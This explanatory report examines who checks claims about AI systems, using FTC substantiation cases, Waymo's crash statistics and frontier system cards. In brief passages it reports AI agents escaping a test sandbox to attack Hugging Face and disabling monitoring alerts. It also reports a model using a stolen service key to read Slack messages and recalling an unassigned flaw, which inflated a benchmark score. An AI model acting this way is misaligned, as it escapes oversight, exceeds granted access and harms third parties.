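# Who checks AI claims: the roles of developers, governments, independent evaluators, journalists and investors

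## Who makes AI claims, and what each checker can see and do

An AI claim is a statement about an AI system, or the company behind it, that other people rely on. Hospitals rely on these claims when buying software, legislators when weighing new laws, and pension funds when buying shares. The company that built the system usually makes the claim and holds most of the evidence for it. Five parties check AI claims: developers, governments, independent evaluators (bodies outside the developer that test its models or examine its practices), journalists and investors. They differ in what they can see, what they can force others to hand over and what they are free to publish.

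### Basic terms

Most AI claims concern a model, the trained program at the core of an AI product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that runs on GPT models. A developer makes a model by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of text and other data. This produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models or substantially extends them.

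Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that solves 130 of a benchmark's 200 programming problems scores 65%, and anyone can compare the scores because every model faces the same 200 problems. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran, the results and the known risks.

A safety framework sets out a developer's published rules, covering more than one model, for which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the early rules as if-then commitments and observed that companies often left them vague and marked them as preliminary. Karnofsky defended this as a way to learn quickly, much as a company ships a rough first version of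 a product and improves it. On that view, critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on whether companies keep revising their frameworks and resolve the open questions they list.

### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that a product uses AI at all. Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told early investors that the app completed purchases by itself, with success rates between 93% and 97%. *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?* (Nisli, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleged in April 2025 that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had handled the vast majority of orders. Lawyers call false claims of this kind AI washing. The SEC also alleged that Saniger had told employees to hide the human labour. If the allegation is right, many people inside the company knew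 that the app relied on it.

A developer may also claim that a system has a particular capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in the system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model substantially outperforms the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests reported there. Anyone who has both models, the tasks and the exact settings can repeat the comparison, but getting all of them is hard.

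Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release takes judgment as well as measurement. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapon, but judged that it fell short of the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A reader could accept every test result and still disagree, because the conclusion also depends on where Anthropic drew the line and how much doubt it accepted. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged to investors, in the filing for its planned public share sale, that it regularly makes judgment calls on whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

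Companies also make claims about their own conduct, especially that they follow their own rules. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents (models that take actions on their own) had got out. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the case. As with Nate, the dispute is over facts, but here the evidence is in server logs, internal messages and the memories of staff.

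### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

An outsider who examines a frontier model can usually just send inputs and read outputs, which Brundage and colleagues call black-box access. White-box access would add the weights, the training data and all other internal information. Their survey of practice up to December 2025 found that most evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary user. The developer alone had the unpublished test results, the training records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. It could also soften or withhold a bad finding, and readers of the system card would have no way to tell.

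Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Weights are valuable and a target for theft, and a detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon could help someone build one. Brundage and colleagues therefore do not ask companies to publish everything. They expect the share of evidence that stays private to grow, partly because companies may use their most dangerous systems only in-house, where customers and academics have no access to them.

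Outsiders find it especially hard to interpret a developer's silence. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or had run them without publishing the results.

A developer also doesn't always know how reliable its own evidence is. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company in that position could hand over incomplete logs in good faith.

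### The five parties compared

| Party | Evidence it sees | Power to compel | Freedom to publish | Hold over money | What it loses by being wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Nearly all of it | Over its own staff | Chooses what to release, within the law on deception | Pays for its own tests, and sometimes for outsiders' | Customers, lawsuits |
| Government | What it demands, if the company answers | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Wide, apart from secrets and open cases | Fines, public contracts | Court cases, public trust |
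| Independent evaluator | What the developer grants | None | What the agreement allows | None, and may need the developer's support | Its reputation |
| Journalist | Public material, leaks, sources | None | Nearly complete, within libel law | None | Credibility, a libel suit |
| Investor | Offering documents, private briefings | Contract terms, lawsuits | Often under a duty of confidence | Can refuse capital | Its own capital |

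Governments have the strongest powers of compulsion, but these are weaker in practice than on paper. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, in the autumn of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that when the office sued in November, it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The figure Bonta quotes most, more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, came from OpenAI itself, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 of those occasions as one violation each, which is only one way to count, each defendant would owe $200,000.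 The state's demands for court orders and the surrender of profits matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

Independent evaluators often have the technical skill that governments struggle to hire, but they have no right to demand access from developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate an OpenAI model in five business days and got four. Under the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. An evaluator may lose access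 if it is too harsh, but readers won't trust its reports if it is too lenient.

Journalists cannot compel anyone to disclose information, but they sometimes expose claims before the authorities act. A news report exposed Nate's claims in June 2022, almost three years before the SEC and federal prosecutors brought charges. Journalists often depend on other people's access to information. Reuters and other outlets saw Anthropic's prospectus because the company was circulating it among investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

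Investors may see documents before the public does, and they can refuse to invest. They also have the most direct reason to judge claims correctly, because they can lose money on false ones, as Nate's backers did when they lost tens of millions of dollars. This incentive weakens after they invest, because shareholders gain when others believe the claim.

The remaining checker is the developer itself, which can see the most but has the worst conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Self-checking still produces evidence that nobody else could, as the 80 incidents show.

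### Testing, auditing and enforcing

People use the words "test" and "audit" loosely, and a company can gain from the confusion by presenting a test as an audit. Suppose a developer states that its model refuses to help anyone make nerve agents, and that staff re-check this after every update. A tester sends the model 1,000 such requests and counts 990 refusals. This measures a refusal rate of 99% but does not show whether staff re-checked anything. An auditor asks for the records of the last twelve updates, finds re-checks for nine of them and concludes that the company broke its own rule three times. A regulator or a court then decides whether the statement misled customers, and can order a fine or a change of practice.

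A tester needs access to the model, an auditor needs private records and a stated standard to check them against, and an enforcer needs legal authority. Even then, each has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the test settings. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise less. Enforcers choose which cases to bring, and their attention varies. The SEC brought no actions centred on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026).

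Brundage and colleagues think governments should mostly not do the auditing themselves, because frontier AI changes quickly, public agencies have trouble keeping specialists, and a state that wrote the rules, inspected the companies and punished them would hold a great deal of power over one industry. They want private auditors under public supervision, roughly as in corporate accounting, and consider a purely private system inadequate.

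### From the 2020 paper to the 2026 proposals

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published statements of principle. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that such principles are not binding and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company keeps to them. Passengers trust aircraft makers because of the technology, laws and institutions around flying, they wrote, rather than the makers' publicity about safety. They therefore argued that AI developers should make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. This is a looser test than mathematical proof.

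The paper makes ten recommendations. Four concern institutions: third-party audits, red-team exercises (in which people attack a system as an enemy would), rewards for people who report flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Three concern software, including one on audit trails that record how a developer built and used a system. Three concern hardware, including one that calls for governments to fund computing power so that academics can test industry's claims. The paper lists four possible forms of audit, from an independent body with government-backed powers of sanction to a company's own audit with published results, but recommends only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. It also says that some important claims cannot be verified.

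At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies voluntarily pledged to support outside red-teaming and third-party evaluation of their models (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025). Enforcement began with the claims that are easiest to check. In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000 over false or misleading statements about their use of AI (Gesmer Updegrove, *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures*, 2026).

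Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when the 2020 paper came out, left in October 2024. In January 2026 Brundage launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to press for outside audits. In an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage said companies "write their own rules". *Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared the same day, proposes much more than a task force. Auditors would get deep and secure access to non-public information, examine the whole company as well as its models, and state on a four-level scale how much assurance their conclusions carry. According to the paper, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist.

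The Hugging Face attack in July brought political pressure. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company) signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new legal duty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreement in November to give four evaluators access to some of its internal systems and staff. The accord had no dates until December, when all six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor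 model safety'*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

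## Turning a claim into a statement that can be tested

Testers, auditors and courts need to know exactly what a claim means before they can check it, and advertisements rarely make that clear. "98% accurate" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which texts were tested, who wrote them and how accuracy was measured. Companies sometimes omit these details because they would weaken the claim, so the checker has to supply them.

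### Four steps, in order

1. Copy the exact words, with the date, the place they appeared and the person or company responsible for them. Companies edit their web pages and news reports round figures, so a saved copy of the original page is worth more than a summary. Separate present facts from plans and praise. "98.3% accuracy" can be wrong, but "one of the most trusted" is much harder to test.
2. Fix the version of the system, the task, the comparison and the denominator, which is the total that the errors are counted against. One error per 100,000 sentences is a far worse record than one error per 100,000 patients.
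3. Write down what result would refute the claim, and do so before seeing any results. If nobody can name such a result, there is nothing to test.
4. Ask what evidence the company held on the day it made the claim. A company that guessed may turn out to be right, but its customers were still relying on a guess.

Whether a claim is true and whether the company had grounds to make it are separate questions, and American advertising law treats them separately.

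### The FTC's rule as a standard of proof

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. Its rule on evidence, called substantiation, grew out of a 1970s case against the drug maker Pfizer. The FTC concluded that buyers should not have to take an "economic gamble" to learn whether a product works as described, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021).

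In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) required companies to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. An objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. So a company without such grounds deceives its customers even if the claim later proves true.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. If an advertisement doesn't indicate any level of proof, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. By these factors, software that summarises hospital records needs much stronger evidence than software that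 suggests holiday captions. Companies are also responsible for what an advertisement reasonably implies, and a figure with a decimal point, such as 98.3%, implies that somebody measured it.

If a company lacked evidence for a claim when it made it, tests run after the FTC starts asking questions cannot make up for that. The FTC may still consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, how good the earlier evidence was, and how broad an order should be. This restriction applies only when the charge is lack of substantiation. If the charge is that a claim was false, evidence from any date counts.

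Anyone buying an AI product can apply this standard without a lawyer by asking for the test report behind the advertised figure, checking that the report predates the advertisement, and comparing the test material with the work the product will do. An ongoing FTC investigation is less useful to a buyer, because the agency requests evidence privately and rarely makes an investigation public before it ends.

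### Workado: 98% of what?

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that flagged sentences as machine-written. The FTC's *Complaint* reproduces the company's web pages from 3 October 2023 and 22 April 2024. They advertised 98.3% accuracy in telling human writing from text by "ChatGPT, Claude, Bard, GPT-4, and more", and described the detector as trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

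Two students in Norway, Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje, trained the model that Workado's product used. They built it for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then posted it for anyone to download. Their Hugging Face page lists this version's accuracy as 98.2% on research abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts and nothing written by Claude, Bard or GPT-4, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

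The testable statement is that the detector correctly labels 98.3% of a mixed set of marketing texts, some written by people and some by the AI models named in the advertisement. If that is true, a checker who ran 1,000 such texts would expect about 17 mistakes and would rarely see more than 27 by chance. The students had already run a similar test, and according to the FTC, their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, equivalent to 255 mistakes in 1,000.

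The FTC also reported that the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. That figure covers only AI-written texts, while the accuracy figure also covers human-written ones. Suppose both figures come from one test with 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written texts. An accuracy of 74.5% means 1,490 correct labels, 532 for AI-written texts and 958 for human-written texts. The model therefore missed 468 AI-written texts and wrongly labeled 42 human-written texts as AI-written.

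The FTC's press release blurred this distinction. It gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and quoted an official saying the product did "no better than a coin toss". Tossing a coin for each of the 2,000 texts would classify about 1,000 correctly, but would also wrongly flag about 500 human-written texts as AI. The complaint more carefully limits the comparison to customers checking whether their own AI-written marketing copy would be detected. Workado was courting those customers, so the charge stands up. A student accused of cheating would care more about the 42 human-written texts that the tool wrongly flagged.

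The FTC alleges that Workado ran no tests of its own and relied on the students' published results for academic text. Results that contradicted the advertisement were also available online.

Workado settled, so no court tested these allegations. The final order, which the commissioners approved 3-0 in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that this evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters because a detector that recognised the chatbots of 2023 may fail on their successors. Workado must also keep its evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making a claim, which lets customers do some of the checking. The order requires no payment, but each later violation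 could cost up to $53,088.

### Pieces Technologies and the rule of three

A test of ordinary size can expose a false claim of 98% accuracy. It is much less useful for checking a claim that errors almost never happen, because it will probably find no errors whether or not the claim is true.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. A hallucination is incorrect or misleading output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived those hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood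 by its figures.

In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a hallucination rate of "<.001" and a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%". Both mean less than one in 1,000. The chief executive added that the company was "on track" for fewer than one in a million, which is a forecast, not a measurement. The advertising that Texas challenged put the critical rate below 0.001% and the severe rate below one per 100,000. These two figures are also equal, but they are a hundred times smaller than the one in the press release. A hospital offered the later figure should have asked whether the software had become a hundred times better or whether somebody had added a percent sign to ".001".

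The next step is to define what counts as an error and choose the unit for the rate. The press release gives the rate per summary, and reports one million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would therefore affect about one patient in 7,200. Pieces credited human supervision for part of its low rate, so the claim should also specify whether errors are counted before or after a person corrects the draft. Pieces used its own scale to classify errors as severe, and told The HIPAA Journal that the industry had no common classification for such errors (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*).

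Once those points are fixed, a checker can calculate how many notes to test. If the true error rate is p and the notes are independent of one another, the chance of finding no errors in n notes is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the checker needs that chance to be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three, and it means that if a check of n cases finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers use it for side effects, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes. To show that the rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, a checker would need about 300,000 notes with no severe errors. Each error found increases the number of notes needed.

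| Severe errors found | Notes needed to support "fewer than 1 in 100,000" at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

Refuting the claim takes far less work. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 notes has about a 1% chance of containing any severe error. A hospital that found one severe error in 1,000 notes would therefore have good reason to doubt the figure, and finding two in 10,000 would be stronger evidence. A hospital that found none in 1,000 could conclude only that the rate is probably below three in 1,000, a limit 300 times the advertised rate.

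The 300,000 figure is also a minimum. It assumes that reviewers catch every severe error, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly people looked. If reviewers miss half the errors, the requirement doubles to 600,000. The figure also assumes that the notes are independent, but 14 summaries of one patient's stay may repeat the same mistake. Sampling one summary per patient avoids that problem.

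Pieces had generated enough notes, more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, but a test also requires checking notes for errors. Clinical Trials Arena reports a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel in which trained clinicians needed an average of 92 minutes to label the errors in one AI-written summary. At that pace, 300,000 notes would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working for a year. Looking only for severe errors would be faster, but even at five minutes a note it would take 25,000 hours. The study suggested letting software screen the summaries before experts review them. Mendel makes that software, which tended to report too many errors. Clinicians would still have to check a random sample of the notes it passed to find out what it had missed.

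The settlement required no payment. For five years, Pieces must disclose what each advertised metric means and how it calculated the number. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures. Disclosure alone would have helped the hospitals considerably, because a buyer who knows how many notes were checked can apply the rule of three in a few seconds.

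### Waymo: 82% fewer than whom?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes much more of what a checker needs. It claims that in 270 million miles driven up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's safety data page gives rates of 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Multiplying each rate by 271.3 million miles gives about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers, a difference of 841.

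Most of the difficulty lies in the 3.77 figure. Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human count. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle count with the lower figure would make the company look worse than it is.

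According to a federal estimate, people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to include unreported crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. Random variation matters less, since a count of 182 crashes gives a range of about 79% to 85% for Waymo's advantage.

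Waymo also adjusts for location, because dense districts have more crashes. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The results differ widely by city.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Crashes avoided, on these figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 128 |
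| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 49 |

San Francisco supplies 30% of the miles but about 59% of the avoided crashes, because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers is so high there. Leaving it out lowers the overall crash reduction from 82% to about 73%. That is still large, but the 82% figure overstates the reduction in Los Angeles, which is 65%.

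Outsiders can check Waymo's side of the comparison because the government requires the crash reports. Under a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), companies that operate automated vehicles must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes property damage, injury or death. The agency can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. Waymo publishes a file that links each crash it counted to the federal report number. It also publishes its miles by city, its comparisons with the benchmark, and the small map areas used in the weighting. Researchers can use these files to recount the 182, try a different correction for unreported crashes, or drop a city.

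The researcher can also question Waymo's decision to exclude crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, and those in which its car was legally parked. Waymo excludes them because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too, and others can use the federal reports to judge whether that is fair. Waymo supplies the mileage itself, but only a large error would matter much. If the true mileage were 10% lower, the reduction would still be about 80%. To bring the reduction down to 70%, reports of about 125 injury crashes would have to be missing, two for every three Waymo counted.

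Airbag deployments in the same data provide a cross-check, because they are less open to dispute than minor injuries and Waymo does not correct its airbag figures for unreported crashes. Its cars had 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, against 1.61 for people, which is again an 82% reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, sorted federal crash reports itself. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimates that only 22% of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies were serious enough for a police report. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The institute has some connection to Waymo, which quotes the institute's chief research officer on its safety page under the heading of research partners.

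The claim holds up well, within limits that the headline figure leaves out. The figure covers city streets, not freeways, in places with little snow. It pools crashes from every software version since the service began, so it describes Waymo's record more than its current cars. It also compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made a harder comparison over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars of model years 2018 to 2021, against 92% fewer than all cars. Waymo does not yet publish a separate rate for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically reliable difference. The company also says the data are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough, a question it addresses through its own approval process before release.

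### The FTC's record and the argument over honest firms

The FTC began a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply in September 2024. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that three of the first five concerned business-opportunity schemes, an old kind of fraud with AI added to the sales pitch. Enforcement continued after the change of administration. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 against companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented what their AI could do.

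Many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, and the FTC applies the same standard of evidence to these as to claims made to consumers. Businesses buy much of the AI on sale, and a small firm may be no better than a household at testing it. The FTC has also charged suppliers who gave resellers deceptive marketing material, on the principle that a company is responsible when it gives others the means to deceive.

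The case of Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, shows how far the FTC will now take that principle. In 2024 the agency objected to a feature that wrote customer reviews, which some subscribers had used to generate tens of thousands of them. A settlement that December banned Rytr from offering such a service, though two commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled the order. The cancellation was the first FTC action to carry out a White House instruction to review past orders that burden AI innovation.

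In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew its customers would. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers, and that it "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". The decision doesn't weaken the substantiation rule, because nobody had accused Rytr of overstating what its product could do. In the order, the FTC also promises to keep acting against companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do.

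Critics have long made a related complaint that the substantiation rule itself can suppress true and useful advertising. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* uses the example of breakfast cereals. Health claims in cereal advertisements led competitors to follow and taught the public about food, and the claims would have done little harm if they had been wrong. The FTC's six factors allow for this by including the benefit of a truthful claim and the cost of proving it. But a company cannot be sure in advance how the agency will weigh them, so a cautious one may not make the claim.

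Supporters of enforcement answer that false claims hurt honest firms too. The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau made this argument when announcing the Workado case, and EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, urged the agency to keep bringing such cases. Companies also have a cheaper forum in the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's review body, which examines claims for accuracy but cannot impose legal penalties. According to Fleischaker, it has objected to companies that advertised AI features before releasing them, staged demonstrations that the product could not reliably match, and based productivity claims on users' impressions rather than measurements. Its approval does not protect a company from the FTC, which makes its own judgment.

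How much the rule discourages an honest company depends on how much work it takes to gather the evidence. Workado would have had almost nothing to do, since the relevant results were already public. A company in Pieces' position might need hundreds of working years, so the critics have a stronger case there. But such a company can still advertise what it has checked. If clinicians reviewed 20,000 notes from different patients and found no severe errors, it could say exactly that, and a hospital could work out that the true rate of severe errors is probably below one in 6,600.

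## What developers must put on the table

Anyone could check Workado's advertisement because two students had published their test results. For a frontier model, the developer runs most of the tests itself, so outsiders depend on what it records and releases. The EU and California now require developers to publish some of this, but companies still decide many of the details.

### The six things a checker needs

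A checker needs to know the exact model version, the test conditions, the raw results, which safeguards were on, which failures the developer knows about, and who approved the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out with the model on 3 September, covers all six to some degree.

A model's name doesn't identify a version. Developers test several checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and often update a model after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models released in September. One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards, so a biology score for Mythos is a poor guide to how Fable will respond to the public.

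Test conditions include the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and any adjustment to the score. On HealthBench Professional, a public test of how well models help clinicians, longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to a headline score of 64.7. OpenAI published the unadjusted score, the answer length and the rule, so readers can undo the adjustment.

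The raw results are the model's full answers and the record of each step it took. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to attack 41 known flaws in a browser component. When OpenAI examined the records, it found a problem that nobody could have found from the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw from memory and used that. OpenAI now thinks the score may be inflated, and it built a second test from flaws disclosed after the period Astra's training data covers.

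Safeguards can greatly change a test result. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%), well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line, but it refused or sidestepped another 16. To be cautious, OpenAI counts those as correct, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio's method, which leaves out refused questions, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. A reader who saw only the 63% would conclude that the model knew too little to be a concern.

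The card also describes known failures. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The card gives four such examples, which are more useful to a checker than a general admission that the model sometimes oversteps.

### How a safety framework turns results into duties

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI placed Astra at High in biology and chemistry, at Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement.

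The cybersecurity rating shows how a checker can compare a threshold with the evidence. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can, without human help, build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into an operating system's core within 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, it solved 86 of 226 challenges but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Whether this amounts to "many" systems is a matter of judgment. OpenAI chose the Critical rating, and its framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company.

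### The Astra card, claim by claim

The table sorts eight of the card's claims by what it would take to check them.

| Claim | Status | What a checker would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, 4.2 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Outsiders can re-test | Ordinary access and the public questions |
| Hidden instructions in files and web pages succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% | Outsiders can re-test, with help | The 1,810 attacks curated by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the test |
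| Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench | Needs inside access | A version without the usual cybersecurity restrictions |
| Astra never attacked a honeypot, a planted target outside its assigned task | Needs inside access | The planted targets and a version without safeguards |
| Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol | Needs inside access | OpenAI employees' coding tasks and its monitoring software |
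| Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text | Needs inside access | The model's full reasoning, not a summary |
| Training put no significant direct pressure on how Astra words its reasoning | Bare assertion | Training records |
| The safeguards are sufficient for public launch | Bare assertion | The internal safeguards report and the reviewers' advice |

Outside researchers may be unable to check a developer's score even when the benchmark is public. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample attack, while a version for vetted security professionals completed 92%. A researcher with an ordinary account could therefore neither confirm nor refute the ExploitBench score.

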